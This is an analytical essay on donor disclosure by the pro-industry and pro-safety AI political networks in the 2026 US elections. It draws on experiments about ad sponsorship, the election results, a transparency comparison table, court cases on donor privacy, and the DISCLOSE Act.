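Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September 2026, but the exposés may not be the reason. It had raised less than $1 million since the end of March, so its income had nearly stopped before the Brockman story or the June exposés. By then Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had already given their $50 million. The network still had more than $20 million in the bank in October, according to Hashim and Irwin, so it had no urgent need to raise more.

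The network also had a new super PAC, Building the Future, which supported data centres. It too reported no donations up to September 30. But it then spent $4.8 million through two campaign arms to support Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The money must have come from new gifts or from elsewhere in the network, so a quarter with no reported donations to Leading the Future does not mean that donors had given up on the cause.

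Ron Conway, the venture capitalist who had given $500,000 to Think Big, is a better example of a donor driven away. In October his spokesman said Conway regretted the gift and would not give again. Conway is a major Democratic donor, and a month earlier about 100 Democratic campaign staffers had signed an open letter asking party leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money. A public link to the group could now harm his standing in the party. Hashim offered a different explanation, that the super PAC had courted donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves. Conway could have objected to those moves even if his gift had been secret, but he would have had less need to announce his regret.

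Leading the Future's position on state laws also softened. It endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores, the act's co-author, and Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315. Transformer noted that OpenAI had just made a similar shift. After its employees objected, the company had dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability and had backed SB 315 instead. Those employees were objecting to a policy, so OpenAI's shift is weak evidence that exposing donors changed the network's views. The network's endorsements also conceded little, since legislators had already passed both measures, and it went on supporting candidates who opposed strict regulation.

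### What happens when voters learn who paid for an ad?

Political scientists studied this question experimentally long before the AI super PACs existed. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed people an attack ad from an unfamiliar group and varied what they learned about its backers. Participants supported the attacked candidate more after learning who the donors were. According to Raw Story (2013), telling participants in a news article that the group kept its donors secret hurt the ad even more than naming the top donors. This suggests that an exposé can damage a 501(c)(4) without identifying its funders.

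*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) also used a fictional ad. The ad worked better when it came from an unknown group than from the opposing candidate, but naming the group's donors removed that advantage. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large donors. This suggests that a safety group funded by thousands of ordinary people would gain little with voters by publishing its donor list.

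A later experiment, reported in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016), gives more detail about the size of the effect. The researchers paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to take part online. Participants read about an invented state senate race and rated both candidates. They then watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent, rated the candidates again and said how they would vote. The researchers randomly varied the notice at the end of the ad.

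| Notice at the end of the ad | Effect on the attacked candidate |
|---|---|
| None | His rating fell by more than 1 point on a 5-point scale |
| The group's name | No significant difference from having no notice |
| The group's name, and a statement that it does not disclose its donors | The notice did little to weaken the ad |
| The group's name and four top donors, with amounts | His rating fell slightly less than with no notice, but the difference was not significant; he got significantly more votes than with the notice about secret donors |
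| The opposing candidate's name | His rating fell significantly less than with no notice |

His rating dropped by more than a point under every notice, and only 16% of all participants said they would vote for him. Naming the donors may have weakened the attack, but the attack still worked. The notice about secret donors had much less effect than the news article in the 2013 experiment. Dowling and colleagues suggested that the notice might be too subtle for most voters, and an article about secrecy is harder to miss than a few words at the end of an ad. They also warned that their ad mentioned "special interests", which may have made all participants think about money in politics and hidden some of the differences.

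Other experiments found smaller effects. In one described by YouGov, what people were told about an ad's sponsor barely changed their support for a hypothetical candidate, although they read a short text instead of watching a real ad. David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, ran an experiment about a ballot measure with more than 1,000 Florida voters, according to the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many campaign finance rules. Some participants read nothing, some read news articles that mentioned the interest groups on each side, and some read those articles plus others. Primo concluded that disclosure added little to what voters could already learn. But Lesenyie, in *Reading the Fine Print?*, found that people tended to trust unknown interest groups, that a name like "Citizens for Safety" could deceive them, and that naming the major donors helped people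 who knew little about the issue.

These results probably overstate the AI exposés' effect on voters in one respect. Participants who were meant to learn about the donors all received that information with the ad. To find out who the donors were, a voter in 2026 had to come across a news story or search the FEC's website, and most people who saw a Think Big ad probably did neither.

In another respect, these experiments may understate the effect of exposing donors. The 2016 experiment used made-up donors, such as "Telanova Technologies", that nobody had an opinion about, whereas many Americans already distrusted the AI industry. Some of Leading the Future's ads also didn't mention AI, so viewers who learned that AI investors had paid for an ad about immigration would learn something the ad didn't hint at.

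Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll and had an obvious interest in that result. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, particularly when they are told only one fact about a candidate. Voters who meant what they said might also turn against candidates supported by Public First, which many reporters call an AI super PAC too.

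### The November 2026 elections

Leading the Future's high win rate is weak evidence that the exposés had no effect, because the group mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its help and despite any publicity about its donors. When NDTV Profit published its post-election analysis, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates the group backed had won, and two races were still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

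Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including Republicans in North Carolina and Montana, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats won in a landslide, and many Republicans without AI money lost too.

The evidence links the result more clearly to AI than to AI's donors. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cited exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but those votes were about the buildings, not a candidate's donors. None of these figures measures how many voters knew who had funded Leading the Future.

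Democrats did campaign against the donors. Miller and colleagues described Big Tech's money as a foil for the party's candidates, and Bores told them that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". But the biggest spender in their account was Elon Musk, who put about $224 million into supporting Republicans in Texas. He was not a known donor to Leading the Future, and voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to like or dislike him. Sherrod Brown, whom the crypto industry had helped to defeat in 2024, won in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres.

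Bores's race is a poor test. He talked about who was attacking him, reporters covered it widely, and he still lost the primary. But voters also heard from Public First, a network with undisclosed donors that supported him. Determining whether the publicity helped him would require comparing his race with similar ones in which nobody publicised the donors, and none of the post-election analyses did this.

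Both networks largely stayed out of close general elections. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and Public First had spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". A general dislike of AI money would explain why both networks held back. If embarrassment over Leading the Future's donors had been the main cause, Public First would have had less reason to do so.

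Public anger about AI probably also made exposing the donors more damaging. If most voters had liked AI, learning that its investors supported a candidate might not have hurt the candidate much. The same anger also affected politicians who had taken the industry's help. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. He may have wanted to show that they had not bought him, or he may just have been responding to the polls.

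### Complaints, inquiries and promised subpoenas

The FEC still has no quorum, so it has not ruled on the Campaign Legal Center's complaint about the Delaware companies. At the time of the complaint, each of the two super PACs had sent more than 90% of its spending to those companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If new commissioners agree with the complaint, the super PACs may have to name the firms that made their ads, but the ruling would not identify any donors to Build American AI or Public First Action.

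Senator Cruz's 2024 letters about staff paid by outside funders, which drew on Politico's reporting, are the clearest example of an official acting on an exposé. On RAND's influence, though, the letters mostly repeated that reporting in official form.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their committees will be able to demand documents that reporters cannot get. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas technology executives would face, but he did not say whether any would ask for donor lists. Some Democrats may be reluctant to ask, because donors on both sides have supported them. Common Dreams cited a report by The Lever, an investigative news site, that the five members of the House Democrats' commission on AI had received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. One of the commission's co-chairs, Valerie Foushee,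 narrowly won her primary after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help her.

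## Did either side meet the transparency standard it asked of the other?

Committees in the new Congress could demand donor lists from both camps, and few of the groups involved have published a complete one. Five questions allow a comparison of the groups on the same terms:

1. Does the group name the donors who pay for its election work?
2. Does it name the donors who pay for its other advocacy?
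3. Does it say who founded it and which organisation, if any, it belongs to?
4. Do the posts and ads it pays for name the payer?
5. If it criticises other people's funding, does it name its own funders?

In the table, a group gets credit for anything it publishes or files, even if the law requires the disclosure. It gets no credit for facts that a reporter uncovered or that a donor announced independently. The answers are current as of the start of December 2026, and a dash means no known activity of that kind.

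| Group | Election donors? | Other donors? | Founders and parent? | Payer of posts and ads? | Own funders, when criticising others'? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Yes | — | Partly | Affiliates' names | — |
| Build American AI | — | No | Yes | Not in the two influencer posts WIRED described | No |
| Innovation Council Action | — | No | Yes | Unclear | — |
| Public First Action | No | No | Yes | Super PACs' names | No |
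| Humans First | — | No | Only after an exposé | — | No |
| Encode | — | Some | Yes | — | — |
| Coefficient Giving | — | Main ones | Yes | — | — |
| American Innovators Network | — | Main ones, without amounts | Yes | Yes, on its petition page | — |

### The eight groups

Coefficient Giving has the best record of the eight. It keeps a searchable list of its grants online, which no law requires, and its critics took much of their evidence from that list. The list shows only the first recipient of the money, so a reader could find the grants to the Center for AI Safety there but not the center's later loan to Humans First.

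The American Innovators Network also voluntarily names its main backers. Encode names some of its funders, but another safety group, the Secure AI Project, does not publicly disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient.

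Leading the Future names its election donors because super PACs have to. It still deserves some credit, since it could have sent the money through Build American AI first and, as Transformer pointed out, did not. But reporters, not the network, revealed that OpenAI's Chris Lehane helped set it up, and its affiliates paid for their ads through Delaware corporations with unknown owners. Koltai searched Google's archive of political ads, which lists the affiliates Think Big and American Mission as the advertisers.

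Build American AI has the weakest record on the industry side, largely because its executive director, Nathan Leamer, has scrutinised other organisations' donors. He attacked Transformer over its funders and then did not provide a list of his own. He also appeared on *Debunking the Doomers*, an episode of The Dossier's podcast about Humans First and data centres. The episode's description says Leamer had been researching Humans First, and it calls the group an operation "seeded by Center for AI Safety money" that was presenting itself as grassroots. Build American AI had itself used paid ads to build the list of supporters that it called grassroots.

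His group's finances are much harder to research. Transformer reported that Leamer oversaw a $10 million ad campaign for federal pre-emption. The only donation on record by the end of 2025, $500,000 from Leading the Future, would have covered a twentieth of that. Nonzero, a newsletter, reported that Leamer did not mention Build American AI in his X profile and wrote only that he worked at the "intersection of tech and public policy".

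Innovation Council Action has done little in public to judge. It announced its leader and a $100 million budget but not its donors. David Sacks endorsed it in March 2026, four months after complaining about "propaganda money" from effective altruists (Fortune, 2025). Much of that money came from donors who publish their grants.

Public First Action fails the standard on disclosing election donors. This is the most serious failure in the table because the group's money was paying for ads while voters were choosing candidates. Its website listed "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. Transformer also noted that the group said it was fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a technology company then valued at $380 billion.

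The group has described its other donors without naming them. In a news article republished by Representative Lieu's office, co-founder Brad Carson said that they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Support from employees of Anthropic's rivals makes the group look less like a vehicle for Anthropic, but nobody can check how much those employees gave or what share of the total that was.

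Humans First campaigned against AI companies' money, but its website did not say who had lent the group money. Amy Kremer, its chair, told the Washington Examiner in May that many people who had taken money from "big AI" would not speak out because they had been "bought and paid for". In the same interview, she said she was raising money. By her reasoning, supporters would want to know who had given money to Humans First.

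### How the two camps compare

The industry's main network, Leading the Future, was far more open about its election money than Public First was. Leading the Future named its donors in its FEC reports. The three Public First super PACs had received only about 15% of their money from named individuals by the end of September, and nearly all the rest came through Public First Action.

On other advocacy, neither camp's main nonprofit names its donors. The public knows more about Public First Action's income than about Build American AI's, but only because Anthropic announced its own $40 million donation. Safety groups look more transparent if Coefficient is counted on their side, since it publishes its grants and no industry-side funder publishes a similar list. This is partly because many industry donors are companies and investors that pay for lobbying and have no grant programme to list.

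The standard each side had asked the other to meet is less clear. Most of these critics argued that a particular group's funding should make people doubt it. That implies the public ought to know about funding in general, but these critics never proposed that every political group should publish a donor list. Public First Action's explicit demands for transparency concerned AI developers, as did those of its largest known donor, Anthropic, which wrote that its first gift was meant partly to "demand transparency from the companies building the most powerful AI models".

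OpenAI made the most explicit demand for donors' names when it subpoenaed nonprofits in 2025. It tried much harder to find out who funded its critics than to tell its partners in the child-safety coalition who was funding that campaign.

### Does a good motive excuse secrecy?

Some people think the industry's money deserves more scrutiny because the donors expect to profit from spending it. Demand Progress built its AI Money Watch site to track Leading the Future and left out the Public First network. The American Prospect (2026), a progressive magazine, said this was because the group had limited resources and Anthropic seemed "at least somewhat less evil".

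Demand Progress promised that its site "cuts through the dark money blizzard", but it left out the network that hid most of its own election donors. Limited resources are a fair reason to start with the larger network, but Citation Needed managed to cover both in its database.

The argument about motive has some force. A strict AI law could cost Andreessen Horowitz a lot of money, whereas someone who donates to an AI safety charity usually gets nothing back, so it makes sense to read the firm's claims about the law more sceptically. But people can only judge a donor's motive this way if they know who the donor is. Public First Action's unnamed donors may be worried researchers with nothing to gain or investors in Anthropic.

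Philanthropy and profit also overlap in this dispute. Pirate Wires (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, estimated that pledged shares could provide well over $100 billion for philanthropy if the big AI companies go public at more than their latest valuations. A higher share price doesn't enrich people who have pledged to give their shares away, but it does mean more money for the causes they care about. That gives some AI safety donors a reason to want a particular AI company to succeed.

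Industry donors can claim good motives too. Greg Brockman said his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, and he may believe it. If sincere donors were exempt from disclosure, both camps would claim the exemption.

### Is transparency about AI models a different matter?

Public First Action could reply that it asked AI companies to be open about dangerous products, not about their political gifts. Transformer accepted that an undisclosed flaw in a powerful model could hurt many people, possibly everyone, while an undisclosed donation might corrupt a politician or mislead voters. But it still thought openness served a similar purpose in both cases, because it lets the public check and criticise what an organisation is doing.

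Someone can consistently want safety reports from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and privacy for a person who gives $500 to a campaign group. That distinction would be a good defence if Public First Action only published research on AI models, but the group also raises money to change what politicians do. When it announced in June that it had raised $80 million, Carson said the money showed that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios. Election disclosure laws exist because voters may want to know who is offering politicians that kind of support.

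Public First Action also criticised its opponents' political money directly, accusing them of trying to buy the election. The distinction between transparency about AI models and transparency about donors does not apply to that criticism.

Leading the Future could use the same distinction in reverse. It names its election donors but spent millions against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. It could say that being open about donations does not commit it to supporting laws about openness in AI development. That seems right, so neither network can answer questions about one kind of transparency by pointing to its record on the other.

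### Would named donors face threats?

The best-known legal argument for donor privacy comes from *NAACP v. Alabama*, a 1958 Supreme Court case. Alabama had ordered the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over the names of its members in the state. The NAACP showed that members whose names had previously been made public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Court ruled unanimously that the NAACP could keep the list private, because fear of reprisals would deter people from joining.

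In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court extended this protection for donors. California had required charities to give the state's attorney general a form naming their large donors. The state was supposed to keep these forms confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three, holding that the state was collecting sensitive information from every charity but needed it for only a few investigations.

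Neither case was about election spending. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that opened the way for super PACs, the Court upheld donor disclosure by eight votes to one. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the Court reasoned that voters need to know who is speaking so they can "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". A bill published by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office (2026) includes a finding that *Bonta* did not change this part of the law. Whitehouse, a Democrat, wants more disclosure, but his reading is sound because California's rule applied to charities whether or not they did anything political.

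The privacy argument is therefore stronger for Humans First, Build American AI and Encode, to the extent that they campaign on issues, than for Public First Action's gifts to super PACs. It also applies to OpenAI's subpoenas. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project resisted handing everything over and later investigated the industry's unnamed backers. These positions are compatible because he was willing to say whether Elon Musk had funded him but objected to giving an opponent the rest of the information.

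The risk to donors is real. The Brennan Center's *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (2026) warned that political harassment and violence were rising while the FEC published personal information on more people than ever. Donors to safety groups also have to consider the government's reaction, since Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that effective altruism became a target of top Trump administration figures in September. An OpenAI employee who secretly supports Public First Action might also reasonably worry about repercussions at work, because the company's president was funding the other side.

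Some people in that position gave openly anyway. The reports of pro-safety super PACs name employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. There is at least one exception, an $85,000 gift to the Public First super PAC from a trader whose name and employer are listed as "Redacted" in Citation Needed's database. The database includes no explanation, so it is unclear who removed the details or whether the trader had received threats.

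Public First Action cited a general policy, not threats, when it declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. A group with evidence that its donors were in danger would have had good reason to say so and could have done so without identifying anyone.

Industry donors can cite fear of harassment with at least as much reason. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and polls show that the public distrusts AI companies. Yet Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could not give to a super PAC without being named in its reports. If fear of harassment justified secrecy for every large election donor, it would have justified secrecy for them too.

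The Brennan Center's proposals address much of this problem. The center wants Congress to protect donors from needless risks to their privacy, but also wants every group that spends on elections to disclose where the money came from. A rule that covers only large donors would protect most of the people who could not afford lawyers or security.

### Disclosing alone, and obeying the law

A group that names its donors while its opponents do not may put itself at a disadvantage, as the pressure on Brockman from OpenAI's employees showed. Coefficient's critics likewise took the figures they used against it from the grants it had published.

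This defence helps Build American AI and Public First Action when they campaign on issues, since each faces a rival nonprofit that keeps its donors private. It does little for Public First Action's election work, because Leading the Future, its opponent in elections, had already reported its donors. Public First Action would have matched its opponent by disclosing its own. Instead, it could attack the billionaires funding the other side while keeping its own large donors private.

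Michael Cohen, one of the Public First network's named donors, had called its use of a nonprofit "pretty standard". Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, similarly said in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) that anonymous political money had become "very normalized". He was describing a trend, and the practice being common doesn't answer the complaint that it deprives voters of information.

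All eight groups could also say that the law permits their secrecy. No court or regulator has found otherwise, though the complaint about Leading the Future's Delaware corporations is still pending. But a camp cannot use this defence if it criticises its opponents for lawful secrecy, and the exposés were rarely about broken laws. The Dossier did not need to show a filing violation to call Humans First astroturf, and Transformer called Public First Action a "dark money" vehicle while acknowledging that its structure was common.

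### The Campaign Legal Center's view

The Campaign Legal Center, which belongs to neither camp, put Anthropic in the same category as OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz in a September 2026 study because they all expect to profit from AI. On that view, Anthropic's support for stricter rules doesn't change its category.

But grouping the donors together hides the fact that Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz want different laws. A voter who supports strong AI safety rules would learn little from a total that combines their money.

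The Campaign Legal Center objects to unlimited spending by a few rich donors as well as to secrecy. It compares AI companies to the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries, and argues that such spending reduces ordinary people's influence. Leading the Future does not meet this standard just by naming the people who gave it tens of millions of dollars. Saurav Ghosh, who works on campaign finance at the center, told Scripps News in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that the network's donors were "a really small group of people", and predicted that their spending would pay off in the new Congress.

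The study calls for three changes: disclosure rules that make it easier to "follow the money", better enforcement of the rule that outside groups must act independently of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited sums. The third change would affect both networks the most, because their super PACs depend on donations larger than candidates may accept. It would also be the hardest to achieve, because it would require overturning *Citizens United*.

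For disclosure, the Campaign Legal Center has long supported the DISCLOSE Act, a bill that Democrats have introduced repeatedly. In Campaign Legal Center's *It's Time for Congress to DISCLOSE Election Spending*, it pointed out that the judges in *Citizens United* had expected "effective disclosure" to accompany corporate election spending, which has not happened. The latest version has these main provisions, according to Senator Whitehouse's office's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026):

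- Groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections would have to disclose promptly who gave them more than $10,000.
- Groups could no longer hide the original donor by passing money from one organisation to another.
- A group could pay for election work from a separate fund and disclose only the donors to that fund.
- Political ads in video, text or audio form would have to identify the top funders of the outside group that paid for them.

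Public First Action would have to change the most. It would have to name the large donors behind the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs, or put money for super PACs into a separate fund and name that fund's donors. A separate fund would partly answer the privacy argument, because people who wanted to pay only for research or public education could remain anonymous. Anthropic's $40 million could stay outside the fund if the company continued to bar its use in elections.

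Leading the Future already reports its donors, but its affiliates' ads would have to include more information. A voter who received Think Big's ad attacking Bores over immigration might have seen a funder's name in it. If the ad named only Leading the Future, the voter would still have had to look up that group's donors.

The act would affect the other groups in the table much less. Build American AI's known campaigns promoted federal pre-emption and competition with China, and Humans First campaigned about AI policy and data centres. Both could probably keep their donors private as long as they stayed out of elections. Innovation Council Action would have to name its large donors only if it spent money on candidates, as early reports said it was likely to. Encode, Coefficient Giving and the American Innovators Network might not have to change anything.

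The sponsored Instagram posts about "building it here" would probably fall outside the act too, because they did not mention a candidate. The act also would not have required Humans First to say who founded it. Requiring issue groups to disclose more would raise the privacy concerns in *NAACP v. Alabama* and *Bonta*, so any such law would need to be narrower than a demand for every donor's name.

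The House has passed versions of the DISCLOSE Act several times, according to the Brennan Center, but none has become law. Even if one did, the FEC would need a quorum to penalise a group that ignored it.
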